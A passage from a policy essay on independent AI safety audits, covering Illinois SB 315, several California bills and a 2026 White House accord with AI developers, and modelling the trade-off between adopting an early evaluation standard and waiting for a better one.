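The coverage statement will matter more once companies have to pass an outside audit. Illinois will be the first US state to require one. From 1 January 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which generally rely on documents developers write themselves.

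The law, SB 315, does not specify an audit method. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Accountants have had such standards for decades, but AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). The first published standard that looks usable could therefore become "generally accepted" by default, regardless of which systems it was piloted on.

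The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. That framework contains the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous. If a developer took a threshold from a pilot of six mid-range models, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance even though nobody had tested the threshold on a model like the developer's. The developer must publish a redacted audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Auditors could attach the coverage statements for the underlying tests. These contain no company secrets, so the developer would have no reason to redact them.

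Levi and colleagues mention no requirement to try out a method before auditors rely on it, but they suggest that developers consider running their own trial audit before 2028. Such trials would be useful, although each developer would choose the auditor and could keep the results to itself. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the state's emergency management agency must issue guidance on the law. If that guidance covers audits, the agency could ask developers to share what they learn from trials.

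California's SB 53 relies even more on the developers, who design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's early choices to shape how it handles AI risk for years, and calls for a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. In effect, the companies under scrutiny are the first to try the methods. The report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, so people who know the law well now work for companies it is meant to oversee.

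Two newer Californian laws are more relevant to pilots. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on both bills, explains that SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Depending on how the state defines an audit, a university team might have to register before helping to run a pilot. Virginia has so far only asked a commission to recommend a licensing scheme.

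At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026. Each agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its internal controls work. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the assessment requirements as broad and found no enforcement mechanism. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that under the accord's text it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

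| Measure | What it specifies about methods | Who would probably try them first |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | Developers that arrange trial audits |
| California SB 53 | Developers choose their own and disclose the evidence | The developers themselves |
| California SB 813 | Working groups will set standards for auditors | Whoever the working groups choose |
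| White House accord | An outside assessment of whether controls work | The six signatories |

The accord reverses the usual gap, because a method that only these six companies have tried would be well tested on frontier models but hardly at all on small developers or deployers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI laboratories were already unhappy about a separate voluntary framework, which the government agreed with major AI companies in August and kept private. If the six companies also keep their standards private, outsiders will not be able to tell which kinds of company the methods suit.

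### Waiting for a better test

The first compulsory audits come less than 18 months after the signing of SB 315. NIST took 18 months to go from its first ARIA plan to a pilot report, and the FDA spent more than five years on Pre-Cert. Organisers who insist on a thorough pilot may finish after auditors have settled on something else. Ziosi calls this an evidence dilemma, in which a government may entrench a policy that doesn't work if it acts too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits.

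For a rough comparison, suppose developers release four dangerous systems a year, or 12 over three years. A test piloted only on mid-range models would catch half of them. A better test would catch 80%, but it wouldn't be ready for a year.

| Choice | Dangerous systems caught in three years |
|---|---|
| Adopt the first test and keep it | 0.5 × 12 = 6 |
| Wait a year for the better test | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 |
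| Adopt the first test and replace it after a year | 0.5 × 4 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4 |

Adopting the first test and then replacing it is the best option, provided that somebody does replace it. If the chance of replacement is q, early adoption catches 6 + 2.4q systems on average, which is more than waiting catches when q is above 0.4 ÷ 2.4, or about one in six.

The answer changes if a weak standard makes developers careless. Suppose developers' own checks would catch 30% of the dangerous systems, but developers drop those checks once an official test exists. Waiting then catches 0.3 × 4 + 6.4 = 7.6 systems, and early adoption is better only if the chance of replacing the test is above two in three. New York City's law on hiring tools shows that a scope written into law can stay too narrow for years, so a two-in-three chance may be optimistic without a fixed deadline.

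If legislators cite a dated version of a standard and leave its thresholds out of the statute, a committee can change the thresholds without a new law. For a test that organisers have tried only on weaker models, legislators could require developers to publish their scores for the first year without passing or failing anyone. Companies would then have less reason to treat a good score as permission to drop their own checks. The standards body could also put an expiry date on any threshold that lacks pilot data. If the body had not tested the threshold on a frontier model by that date, the threshold would lapse and developers would go back to only publishing their scores.
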